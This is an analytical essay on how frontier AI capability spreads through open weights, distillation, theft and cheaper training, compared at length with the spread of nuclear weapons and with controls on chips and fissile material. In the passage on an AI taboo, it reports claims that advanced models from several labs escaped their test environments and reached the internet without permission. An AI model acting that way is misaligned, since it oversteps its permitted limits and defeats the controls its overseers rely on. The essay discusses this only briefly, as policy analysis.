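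Moonshot also tried to make K3.1 Pro less useful to hackers by removing material related to cyberattacks from the training text and the reinforcement-learning environments. On the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0 per cent, compared with 90.5 per cent for a similar version without these measures, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The reduction was modest, and K3.1 Pro still did better than its predecessor. Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid releasing open weights that would advance the frontier of cyber capability.

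Someone with the weights could probably undo much of this by training the model on the missing material, and Moonshot could not stop them. A developer also cannot recall a model after people have copied it, which is why some proposed treaties would restrict the publication of weights.

A model can be months behind the frontier and still do serious damage. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capability. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each.

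### Distillation

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model large numbers of tasks, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This avoids much of the trial and error of reinforcement learning, because the stronger model has already found good solutions. It could save a lot of compute. American developers now use more than half their compute for reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

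DeepSeek showed how well distillation can work when it trained one of its own small models on 800,000 examples from its strongest model. The small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent. But the model being trained has to be big enough. DeepSeek also distilled R1 into several of Alibaba's Qwen models. On AIME, a mathematics competition, the Qwen model with 32 billion weights scored 72.6 per cent and the one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9, compared with 79.8 for R1.

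The best-documented distillation campaigns are those Anthropic has accused its Chinese competitors of running. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude models. By September 2026, Anthropic was accusing five Chinese firms of collecting over 180 million messages in five months.

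This data is cheap for what it offers. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $20 per million output tokens, so 100 billion would cost about $2 million.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these accusations, and several Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress. Chinese officials told their American counterparts that it is a standard technique, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. They are right, and OpenAI itself offers customers tools for distilling its models (CNAS, 2026). The dispute is about developers who distill models covertly, on a huge scale and against the provider's terms.

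Distillation is probably a large part of why Chinese developers follow American ones so closely. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, that America's advantage in compute should give it a lead of about 13 months and that distillation closes about half of that lead. The estimate is based on little evidence, some of it from DeepSeek's experiments with R1. But Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington also thinks the gap could almost double without distillation.

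A developer that relies on distillation will find it hard to take the lead. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to a Chinese report cited in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he argued that copying Claude could at best keep narrowing the gap. Such a developer also needs its own compute, and probably still has to do large-scale reinforcement learning for its model to reason well on a wide range of tasks.

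American companies are now making distillation harder. Anthropic hides its models' full reasoning and tries to detect mass collection of their outputs. Based on early evidence, the company thinks these measures have cut the harvested data by 90 to 99 per cent, but it expects attackers to find ways round them. Hidden reasoning offers less protection in programming, because customers can still see the code a model writes and the commands it runs, and a rival can train on those.

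### Theft

A thief who copied the weights of a closed model would get all of its abilities at once, and could train away its safeguards. The thief would still lack the training data, the developer's experience and the chips to run the model. The copy would also soon be outdated, so the thief would have to steal a new model every few months to stay at the frontier.

There seems to be no publicly confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights. The closest documented case is that of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets for taking confidential files about Google's AI chips and data centres. The files could help someone build a computing cluster but contained no finished model.

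The size of a model's weights offers a little protection against theft. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and a closed frontier model's may well be as large. A thief could copy a file that size in about three and a half hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. At a hundredth of that speed, it would take about two weeks, which gives the owner more time to notice. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had begun limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights.

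### Paid access

The fastest way to get a new capability is to pay for access to the model. A customer can use it on the day it goes on sale without owning any AI chips, but the provider or its government can cut off access at any time. The legal publication Lawfare reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and that customers did not get them back until 1 July.

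Some users get around such restrictions. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, but ChinaTalk describes a grey market in which resellers provide access through foreign proxies. Some of them also sell their users' questions and Claude's answers as training data, which provides another source for distillation.

### Rebuilding at lower cost

A follower can also train its own equivalent once that becomes cheap enough. It then owns the weights and has a team with the experience to build the next model, though the leading models will have improved by then.

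Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, cost $4.6 million to train, according to t3n's *Kimi K2 Thinking*. That is plausible for the final run, since Epoch AI estimates that it took 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would cost about $3 million at the chip-time price in the earlier example of a frontier training run. But Moonshot also had to pay its researchers and run experiments, so a company starting from nothing could not build the same model for $4.6 million.

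Individual models are a poor guide to how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls. The version of DeepSeek-R1 released in May 2025 used an eighth as much compute as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released three months earlier, and Epoch AI gives the two almost the same score. Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, slightly outscored Grok 4, which was less than seven months older and had used 86 times as much compute. These ratios are too high to use as a general rate. Epoch AI thinks Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size, and the Chinese developers may have trained their models on American models' answers.

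### How far behind does a smaller budget put a follower?

A simple model gives a rough answer. Suppose the cost of reaching a given capability falls by a constant factor every year. A follower can afford what the leader has today once the cost has fallen to the follower's budget:

lag in years = ln(leader's budget ÷ follower's budget) ÷ ln(yearly factor by which cost falls)

If the cost of developing a given capability falls threefold a year, a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget is about 2.1 years behind, and each further tenfold cut in budget adds another 2.1 years.

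*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, which matches the threefold annual rate. Including cheaper chips would bring the annual fall in cost to nearly fourfold.

IFP's more recent estimate implies a faster rate. IFP estimates that American laboratories have 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones and a 13-month lead before distillation, which in this formula means a factor of about 13 a year. Part of that must come from growing budgets, because a follower that spends more each year catches up with an old model sooner. If budgets grow by a factor of 2.5 a year, the cost falls about fivefold a year. This is a rough inference from a single estimate, but fivefold is probably closer to the current rate than threefold.

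| Yearly factor | Assumption | Lag with a tenth of the budget | Lag with a hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Older estimate, follower's budget stays the same | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 5 | Newer estimate, follower's budget stays the same | 1.4 years | 2.9 years |
| 13 | Newer estimate, follower's budget grows 2.5 times a year | 0.9 years | 1.8 years |

The first two rows show how long a follower takes to match the leader's current model. A follower whose budget never grows falls about four months further behind the moving frontier each year.

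The formula leaves out copying, so it overestimates the lag for followers that copy a lot. For Chinese developers, IFP's figures give a lag of 13 months, but the measured lag is about seven. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* starts from a smaller American advantage in compute, about fivefold. With a yearly factor of 13, the formula gives a lag of seven and a half months for that advantage, but the article predicts three to six.

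The formula underestimates how long other followers would take. It assumes that compute costs the same everywhere, but the AI Futures Project estimates that sanctions make it about 60 per cent more expensive for Chinese companies, which alone would add about two months. The formula also assumes that small developers benefit as much from new methods as large ones, although some methods save more compute in larger training runs. It also leaves out know-how, which a government may lack even with a large budget.

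### Measured lags in late 2026

In late 2026, the best open-weight model was two to three months behind the best public model on one common scale. Other evidence suggests the gap was closer to half a year.

The shorter figure comes from Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. For each open-weight model, he counted the days between a closed model on public sale first reaching the same score and the release of the open model's weights. The scores come from Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, which is meant for comparisons over time. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337, on 4 November, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score. By 3 December no better open-weight model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days, and Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. The strongest American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

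Two government bodies have found longer lags. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute estimated a lag of four to seven months for open models, compared with six to ten months at the start of 2025.

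| Measured by | Models | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models, average since 2023 | 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, average for early 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight model in cyber tests, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | Open-weight models, 2026 | 4–7 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, 2026 | 8 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 3 December 2026 | 3 months |
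| Raschka | Amazon Ergo, 3 December 2026 | 6 months |

Much of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions, which developers can train on, and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz suspected that K3 did better on benchmarks than in practice, and guessed that it was about six months behind.

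A change of tests and the release of Claude Fable 5.2 also made Kimi K3.1 Pro look much further behind on Artificial Analysis' main index. At its launch on 23 October it scored 55, three points behind the leader. About a month later it scored 47, 18 points behind the leader's 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*.

Raschka's figures show no clear long-term trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind on its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* describes a cycle in which the leaders jump ahead and open models then catch up.

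All these figures measure past lags. The blogger scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the time a follower will need to reach today's frontier is a separate quantity. It depends on how fast the follower improves from now on. Measured lags also leave out unreleased models. ChinaTalk adds about two months to the American lead because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models internal for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

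### How nuclear weapons spread

Spies, friendly governments and smugglers all helped nuclear weapons spread, but most recipients still had years of work to do. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence the design of the bomb. Soviet engineers largely copied it, but they needed four years, mostly to obtain the plutonium.

Some governments helped others directly. In 1957 the Soviet Union promised China a sample bomb, but changed its mind and withdrew its advisers in 1960. China completed its enrichment plant alone and tested a bomb in 1964. France helped Israel build a reactor and a plant to extract plutonium, which were more useful than any drawing. China reportedly went further in the early 1980s, when it gave Pakistan a bomb design and enough highly enriched uranium for two weapons. Such transfers have been extremely rare.

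The best-known smuggler was Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who copied centrifuge designs while working for a Dutch company in the 1970s. He used them to build Pakistan's enrichment programme, and his network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Libya also received drawings of a bomb. In October 2003, American and allied officials intercepted a ship carrying thousands of centrifuge parts to Libya, which gave up its programme two months later. After years of purchases, Libya had assembled only a few small groups of centrifuges and had not enriched any uranium with them.

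A country that reads a published AI method still has to do the expensive work of training a model, much as Libya had a nuclear weapon design but no fissile material. Model weights are the result of that work, and *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) notes that they spread cheaply once they are out. A government that downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro has the trained model the same day, with no physical shipment for customs to intercept.

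### Running the copies

One argument that copying changes little is that a model is useless without chips to run it. Kimi K3 needs at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips, and Mozilla's suggested set-up has 64 or more. Mozilla describes such models as open but not runnable by most people who have them. Smaller models need less hardware but are weaker. On the index Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on one server was 10 points below the top score, and the best that fits on a single chip was 23 points below.

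Governments can easily afford this hardware. Eight chips would cost about $700,000 and 64 about $5.4 million, based on the cost per chip of the Meta site in Utah, including the building. A country under a chip embargo might have to smuggle them in, but eight chips are much easier to hide than an enrichment plant.

A national service needs many more chips. With the model and the 100 million users of the earlier example, it would need roughly 46,000 running all the time, and more in practice. Even Chinese developers have struggled to serve large numbers of users. Moonshot apologised for slow service when it released Kimi K2 in July 2025. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* suggests that the chip shortage is one reason Chinese companies publish their weights, since foreign firms with more chips can then serve the models for them.

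Copying therefore spreads the use of AI more evenly than the power that comes from it, because that power also depends on how much compute a country has. If every country had the same weights, the United States, with 72 per cent of the world's AI compute, could still run about seven times as many copies as China. That would be a large advantage in any work that can be divided among many copies, such as AI research.

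The advantage shrinks as models become cheaper to run. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that open models already reduce the compute that Chinese factories need to use AI effectively. Those factories then produce industrial data that helps China improve its AI, even if export controls limit its training compute. For some other purposes, the number of copies hardly matters. An attacker breaking into one company's network may need only a few chips for a few days, and can rent them.

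## Why do only nine states have nuclear weapons, and do the same reasons apply to AI?

In February 1963 Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, gave President John F. Kennedy a secret study of which countries might soon get the bomb. It listed eight that could have one by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, West Germany and Israel. McNamara expected many more to follow, because a bomb might become two to five times cheaper. A month later, when only four states had tested a nuclear weapon, Kennedy warned at a press conference that 15 to 25 might have them by the 1970s. This account comes from Robichaud's Asterisk essay, which draws on Peter Lavoy, a former US security official who reviewed the declassified documents.

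Half the countries on McNamara's list went on to build nuclear weapons. China tested a bomb in 1964, Israel secretly built one in 1967, India tested one in 1974 and South Africa built its first some years later. Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany never built one. Pakistan and North Korea, which have nuclear weapons today, were not on the list. In all, ten countries have built them, including South Africa, which later dismantled its own. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine were left with Soviet warheads on their soil in 1991 and gave them up in return for economic help and security assurances. Even with those three included, the total over eight decades is thirteen, which is below the lower end of Kennedy's range.

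Kennedy was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests when he gave his warning, so he had a reason to choose alarming numbers, and the alarm may have helped prevent the spread he warned of. But the CIA also overestimated how far the weapons would spread. After India's test, it named ten more countries that could develop them. Since then, only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea have done so.

Most of these forecasters counted the countries that could build a bomb and assumed they would want to. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that every country physically able to build one had so far given in to the temptation. Canada, which had worked on the wartime bomb project and ran its own reactors, was arguably an exception even then. Sam Altman expressed a similar view in 2019, paraphrasing the physicist Robert Oppenheimer as saying that "technology happens because it is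 possible".

The two dozen or so states with nuclear latency are the best evidence against this view. If that count excludes the nine nuclear powers, about 33 countries have the bomb or could get it fairly soon, but only 27 per cent of them have it.

### Means and motive

A country may have no nuclear weapons because it lacks the means, such as fissile material, enough engineers or a willing supplier, or because it lacks a motive strong enough to justify the cost and trouble. Robichaud draws on a 2011 review of the research by Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, who had earlier divided the motives into three kinds. Some governments want protection from a rival. Sometimes generals, scientists or politicians push for a bomb programme because they stand to gain from it. And some leaders think a great nation ought to have the bomb. Similar considerations can also lead a country to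 go without one. An ally's protection can make a bomb unnecessary, a new government can have different interests, and leaders can come to see the weapon as a disgrace.

Robichaud argues that there are only nine nuclear states mainly because nearly all the others weighed the benefits and drawbacks of nuclear weapons and decided against them. The timing supports him, since the number of nuclear states hardly grew even as the know-how spread and more countries acquired reactors. Pakistan and North Korea also showed that a poor country could build them.

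The technical means still mattered, because the export controls that followed India's test made secret programmes slower and riskier. A programme that takes twenty years has to last through several changes of government and foreign policy, and many programmes did not.

Robichaud credits protection by allies, international controls, the threat of sanctions or force, and a norm against having nuclear weapons with limiting the number of nuclear states. He thinks the norm may have mattered most. That is hard to test because countries that never start a weapons programme leave few records of why, so countries that started one and then stopped provide better evidence.

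### The countries that stopped

Sweden began nuclear weapons research in 1945 and planned to get plutonium from its own reactors. In the 1950s its military leaders wanted the bomb, but the governing Social Democrats were divided and kept postponing the decision. Sweden could have paid for a bomb, but by the mid-1960s support had weakened in the armed forces too, because a bomb would have taken money from aircraft and other conventional weapons. Sweden signed the NPT in 1968.

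South Korea depended much more on an ally. Its president, Park Chung-hee, started a weapons programme in the early 1970s, after the United States had withdrawn about 20,000 troops, and arranged to buy a plant from France that could extract plutonium. The United States pressed both governments until South Korea cancelled the purchase in 1976. Taiwan, which faced a nuclear-armed China, also worked on a weapon. American officials made it stop in the 1970s and again in 1988, when the deputy director of its nuclear research institute fled to the United States with evidence that the work had continued.

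Taiwan and South Korea both pursued nuclear weapons despite accepting the NPT's obligations. Taiwan ratified the treaty in 1970 and South Korea in 1975, while Park Chung-hee's programme was still running. American leverage stopped them, which suggests that the norm against acquiring nuclear weapons was still quite weak.

Argentina and Brazil each built enrichment plants under military rule and refused for decades to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. After civilians took over, in 1983 and 1985, the two presidents visited each other's nuclear sites, and in 1991 the countries set up a joint agency to inspect those sites. Democracy may get a little too much credit for this, since the generals had already signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1980. The two countries also had no serious dispute that a bomb would have helped with, though elected leaders did have less reason to indulge the officers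 who wanted one.

South Africa gave up nuclear weapons it already had once its motive for keeping them was gone. By 1989 the Cuban troops it had fought in Angola were going home, the Soviet threat was fading, and the government wanted to end the country's isolation. Critics have long suspected that it also did not want to leave six bombs to a black majority government.

Libya is a less clear case, because it also lacked the means. Its weapons programme had made little progress when it gave it up in 2003, under American and British pressure and after years of sanctions. Eight years later, NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its leader, Muammar Gaddafi. North Korea's government promptly cited Libya as a reason to keep its own weapons.

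### The countries that went ahead

Pakistan, Israel, India and North Korea all had strong security motives for building nuclear weapons. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, a former prime minister of Pakistan, said that his people would "eat grass or leaves" if they had to in order to get a bomb. Pakistan had lost a war to India in 1971 and saw India test a nuclear device three years later. Israel had fought its neighbours repeatedly and had no formal defence treaty with any country. India had lost a border war to China in 1962, and China tested its bomb two years later. North Korea had the United States as an adversary and had lost Soviet protection by the 1990s.

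People usually judge how determined a state was to build nuclear weapons by whether it succeeded, so the successes don't show that a determined state can't be stopped. Saddam Hussein in Iraq and Muammar Gaddafi in Libya were surely determined, and neither obtained a nuclear weapon.

The successful states also faced less pressure than they might have, because major powers had other priorities. The United States cut off aid to Pakistan in 1979 over its enrichment plant, then resumed it in 1981 because it needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. By most accounts, President Richard Nixon agreed in 1969 to tolerate Israel's arsenal as long as Israel kept quiet about it. China never cut off North Korea completely.

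### How much credit do the rules deserve?

Two experts writing in Foreign Affairs in September 2026 think that people who want to govern AI on the nuclear model view the nuclear record too favourably. Their article, which the Azerbaijani site Minval published in Russian, argues that pressure from the superpowers often restrained states more than international institutions did, and that some programmes were too expensive. South Korea and Taiwan gave in to American promises and threats, including the threat of losing military support. According to the article, Sweden and Switzerland decided against nuclear weapons because of cost, and Argentina and Brazil because of democracy. It says the rules did almost nothing to stop states that were determined and could withstand the pressure.

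They attribute the long absence of nuclear war partly to luck. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officers planned an invasion of Cuba without knowing how many Soviet nuclear weapons were there, and a Soviet submarine nearly fired a nuclear torpedo. An American spy plane also strayed into Soviet airspace, and the fighters sent to escort it home carried nuclear missiles.

The debate has practical consequences because many people draw lessons for AI from this history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that do so. If American pressure was the main reason so few states have nuclear weapons, copying the inspection agency and the treaty for AI would leave out the more important cause.

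The Foreign Affairs article is mostly right about the countries that started a programme. The South Korean and Taiwanese cases are hard to explain any other way. But these countries are a biased sample, because far more governments never seriously wanted a bomb and so needed no pressure. Robichaud's norm probably explains more about those governments, along with the fact that most countries have no enemy against whom a nuclear weapon would be useful.

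Pressure and rules also depended on each other. Inspectors could tell Washington that a state was cheating, and the treaty gave other governments a reason to join in the sanctions. But Robichaud compares the treaty in its early years to a white picket fence. It became much of a barrier only after about three decades and shocks such as India's test and the discovery of Iraq's secret programme.

### Would the superpowers cooperate on AI?

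Pressure on countries not to build nuclear weapons worked partly because both superpowers wanted to stop their spread. From 1965 the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) together while threatening each other with nuclear destruction. The United States also restrained its allies, and the Soviet Union did the same in Eastern Europe.

The United States and China have no such understanding about AI. According to NIPP (2026), an American defence policy think tank, the United States is openly trying to win what it regards as an economic and technological race, and has removed regulations to move faster. In July 2025, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and offered to share technology, so it is not trying to keep other countries from having AI. NIPP considers the move an attempt to build a rival to the Western institutions that test advanced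 models.

Neither leading country is keen to restrain itself either. Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, describes the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries would be safer if they slowed down together, but each fears the other would cheat. President Donald Trump has said, "Whoever wins AI wins." Cold War rivals could learn to cooperate because they played the same game many times. Kluth doubts that AI is stable enough for that and thinks it may be closer to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve.

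The United States and the Soviet Union were also racing, and ended the Cold War with about 57,000 nuclear weapons between them, yet they still restrained third countries. China and the United States could conceivably strike a similar bargain over AI, but both would have to give up customers and influence, whereas the superpowers had neither to gain from a bomb programme in Sweden or Taiwan.

### The other restraints

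America's promise to defend West Germany and Japan gave them much of the protection that their own nuclear weapons would have provided. The nearest equivalent in AI is dependable access to someone else's model. This is better than a military guarantee in one respect, because customers can see every day that the model works, while nobody knows until war begins whether an ally will risk its own cities. But access can end overnight, as it did for some American models in June 2026.

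The two arrangements also differ in what a country has to give up. American protection came with an understanding that the ally would not build a bomb, and South Korea risked losing that protection when it tried to develop one. AI companies will sell to a country whether or not it trains its own models. Their closest equivalent is a ban on distilling their models, which limits one way of building a rival but leaves a country free to use others.

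Sanctions punish a state for breaking a rule or appearing to. No treaty forbids a country to train a large AI model, so there is no violation to punish. American export controls keep the best chips from China and Russia, but they are meant to deny those countries the means to train such models, and they may even have strengthened China's motive to do so. Robichaud thinks that nuclear sanctions had mixed results against the hardest cases and did more good by deterring other countries, which requires a rule that those countries know they must not break.

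#### Is there a taboo?

Hiroshima and Nagasaki showed people clearly what nuclear weapons do. The Foreign Affairs article points out that AI has had no such moment. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have reported that advanced models got out of their test environments and reached the internet without permission, which caused alarm in Washington. But the incidents did no large-scale damage, and according to the article, they are unlikely to sustain political pressure for years.

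The nuclear taboo took years to form after August 1945. In 1955 President Dwight Eisenhower said he saw no reason not to use nuclear weapons on military targets as one would use a bullet, and Swedish officers in those years discussed them much as they discussed artillery. The lack of an AI taboo in 2026 is therefore weak evidence about whether one will exist in 2040.

It is not obvious, though, what a taboo on AI would forbid. The nuclear norm is about possession, which is easy to define. Robichaud suggests norms against deploying systems that people could clearly misuse or that could escape human control. A country could obey both norms and still train frontier models, so even strong norms of this kind might do little to reduce the number of countries that build them.

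For now, countries gain prestige only by building AI, not by forgoing it. In 1967 Latin American governments agreed on the first treaty to keep nuclear weapons out of a populated region, and all 33 countries in Latin America and the Caribbean eventually joined. They wanted to reassure one another, so that no country had to build a bomb in case a neighbour did. Today institutions from the same region are adapting a language model together, and no neighbouring country sees this as a threat.

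#### Who pays, and who decides?

Nuclear weapons earn no revenue, so Swedish leaders had to weigh a bomb against the aircraft they could buy for the same money, and they chose the aircraft. An AI model can earn money from customers in almost any industry. Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, a Romanian summary of the Foreign Affairs article, mentions AI uses from medicine to military operations, while the uses of nuclear technology are fairly well defined. In the United States and China, companies and their investors pay most of the cost of frontier models because they hope to make a profit, so the government does not have to choose between a model and fighter aircraft.

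In a country without such companies, the state would have to pay, and the cost would discourage it much as it discouraged Sweden from building a bomb. Cost may be a stronger deterrent for AI, because a country can subscribe to another country's AI or download a model that is a few months behind, while Sweden had no way to subscribe to another country's bomb. A finance minister who questions the need for a national frontier model therefore has a much stronger case than a Swedish minister who questioned the need for a bomb in 1960.

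The difference in who pays also changes how domestic politics can restrain a programme. A nuclear programme needs a government's approval to begin, and a later government can cancel it, as those of Argentina, Brazil and South Africa did. AI companies can start without such approval, so a government that wants to abstain has to pass a law to stop them. Outside pressure also has to persuade more people than it did in South Korea, where the United States mainly had to convince one president to end the nuclear programme.

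Gibbons compares the heads of AI companies to American presidents, who can order a nuclear launch on their own authority. Altman or Amodei can decide to release a model that others might use to cause great harm, and the public has little say. The comparison is imperfect because the harm would come later and through other people's choices. Gibbons also quotes the argument in Foreign Affairs that nothing in the nuclear world is comparable to the public release of "a generally usable, improvable, and potentially transformative capability". But in both cases, very few people control a decision that could affect millions. Political unease about this is not new, and members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's authority to use nuclear weapons first.

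*The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) argues that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than designing international frameworks. This seems right if companies are the ones building AI. A government's international promise not to build it would mean little if the government had no legal power over its own developers.

#### Could countries bomb each other's data centres?

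Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian enrichment plants in June 2025. How well such attacks work is disputed. According to the Foreign Affairs article, Israeli strikes destroyed the Iraqi and Syrian programmes. This is too simple for Iraq, because Saddam responded to the 1981 attack with a larger secret programme. Robichaud notes that UN inspectors dismantled that programme after Iraq lost the Gulf War of 1991.

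*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposed an AI counterpart to nuclear deterrence called "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, in which states deter a rival's bid for superintelligence by threatening to sabotage it. They could hack the project or, if that failed, attack its data centres. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* distinguishes two claims in the paper, that countries are already in this situation and that they should try to make it more stable. The IAPS article mostly discusses China sabotaging an American project, but suggests that Russia may have more reason to do so because it cannot otherwise compete.

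Attacking an AI project would differ greatly from the Israeli strikes. The two countries at the AI frontier have nuclear weapons, which Iraq and Syria did not, so bombing a data centre in Tennessee or Inner Mongolia would risk a nuclear war. Hacking therefore seems more likely. An enrichment programme also depends on one or two plants, while the leading AI companies have many sites and can keep copies of their weights elsewhere, so an attack might delay them by months rather than a decade.

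Even if MAIM works, it applies only to projects that a rival sees as a threat. No state is likely to attack the Swiss computing centre that trained Apertus, for example. MAIM could slow the leaders down but would hardly affect how many countries build ordinary large models.

### Few builders, many customers

The reasons countries had for not wanting the bomb are weak or missing in AI. The important exception is that a country can usually buy AI instead of building it. Cost and access to foreign models discourage countries from building their own frontier model, while profit, prestige and distrust of foreign suppliers encourage it.

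Germany shows how these forces can balance. Matching Anthropic's current spending on compute would cost Germany about 0.8 per cent of its GDP, which it could afford for something as important as national survival. If frontier spending kept growing at its recent pace, however, the cost would reach 5 per cent of GDP after two years. No German government has wanted a frontier model enough to spend that much, but Germany has not renounced advanced AI and would welcome a frontier developer funded by others.

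This makes the number of AI builders less likely to stay small than the number of nuclear states. McNamara feared that cheaper bombs would mean more nuclear powers, but most countries that had not wanted a bomb still did not want one when the price fell. A country that lacks advanced AI only because of the price will build it when the price drops. This is already happening with models behind the frontier. At the frontier, the number of countries will stay at two only while the leaders can keep raising their spending. If their investors lost patience and budgets levelled off, a country with a tenth of the leaders' budget could match their models within a year or two, at least on rough estimates of how fast costs fall.

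Countries outside the nuclear club also have a reason to keep it small that mostly doesn't apply to AI. A state without nuclear weapons is safer if its neighbours have none, which is why so many governments accepted inspectors and helped to punish cheats. But when another country builds a frontier model, states without one usually gain, because they have another supplier to bargain with. They might change their minds if they came to fear the models themselves. Until then, the main supporters of a small AI club are likely to be its members, who will have to police it without much help from other countries.

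This does not mean that 15 or 25 countries will soon be training frontier models. Kennedy's advisers overestimated the spread of the bomb because they saw that many countries could build it and assumed those countries would want to. With AI it is easy to make the opposite mistake, by assuming that every country announcing a national AI strategy will find the chips, researchers and money it needs.

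## Could controls on chips work as controls on uranium and plutonium have?

Controls on chips can make a frontier model slower and more expensive to train, but they probably can't delay the spread of an AI capability for decades, as controls on fissile material have helped to do for the bomb. In some ways chips are easier to control than uranium and plutonium, since very few companies make them and a large cluster is hard to hide. But the number of chips needed to train a model of a given quality falls every year, and once a developer publishes the weights, other countries don't need to train the model at all.

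### Chips and fissile material compared

The IAEA assumes that a small amount of nuclear material, which it calls a "significant quantity", could be enough for one bomb. For plutonium, that amount is 8 kilograms, which would take up less than half a litre. The nearest AI equivalent is the cluster of about 58,000 chips in the earlier example of a frontier training run. Nvidia's current systems put 72 chips in a rack that weighs more than a tonne, so that cluster would fill about 800 racks.

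| Property | Fissile material | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Amount that matters | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | About 58,000 chips |
| Scarcity | Only special plants make it, and nobody sells it for weapons | On open sale, though demand exceeds supply |
| Suppliers | 6 to 59 makers of each controlled dual-use good | 1 to 3 firms at many steps |
| Detectability | Radioactive, but a small enrichment plant is easy to hide | Not radioactive, but a large cluster is easy to see |
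| Countability | Inspectors weigh and sample it, with some error | Separate objects with serial numbers |
| Shelf life | Thousands of years or more | About four years at the frontier |
| Substitutes | None | Older, Chinese or rented chips, better methods, published weights |

The small number of suppliers is the best reason to think that chip controls could work. When 59 companies make a product, a buyer refused by 58 of them may still get it from the last one. In the AI supply chain, a few governments can agree to close off a whole step. Belfield and his co-authors estimated that the most advanced AI chips are only about 1 in 400,000 of all chips, so the controls would also restrict very little of the chip trade.

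Chips are also easier to count than plutonium, because each is a separate object that is either in its rack or missing. Japan designed its reprocessing plant at Rokkasho to separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, much of which moves through pipes and tanks dissolved in acid. A measurement error of 1 per cent would amount to 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities.

Radiation helps inspectors find nuclear material at borders and identify traces of it inside a plant. Chips emit none, so they are harder to detect in transit (Sastry et al., 2024, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*). Once installed in a large cluster, however, chips are easier to find than an enrichment plant. Iran built one inside a mountain at Fordow, and Western governments revealed it only in 2009. A cluster that draws 130 megawatts needs a substation and rows of cooling equipment, which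 are visible in satellite images.

The short life of chips also gives exporters lasting leverage, because a developer at the frontier has to keep buying new ones. Belfield considers this crucial to his proposal. Plutonium-239, by contrast, has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so an embargo does nothing to a country that already has enough of it.

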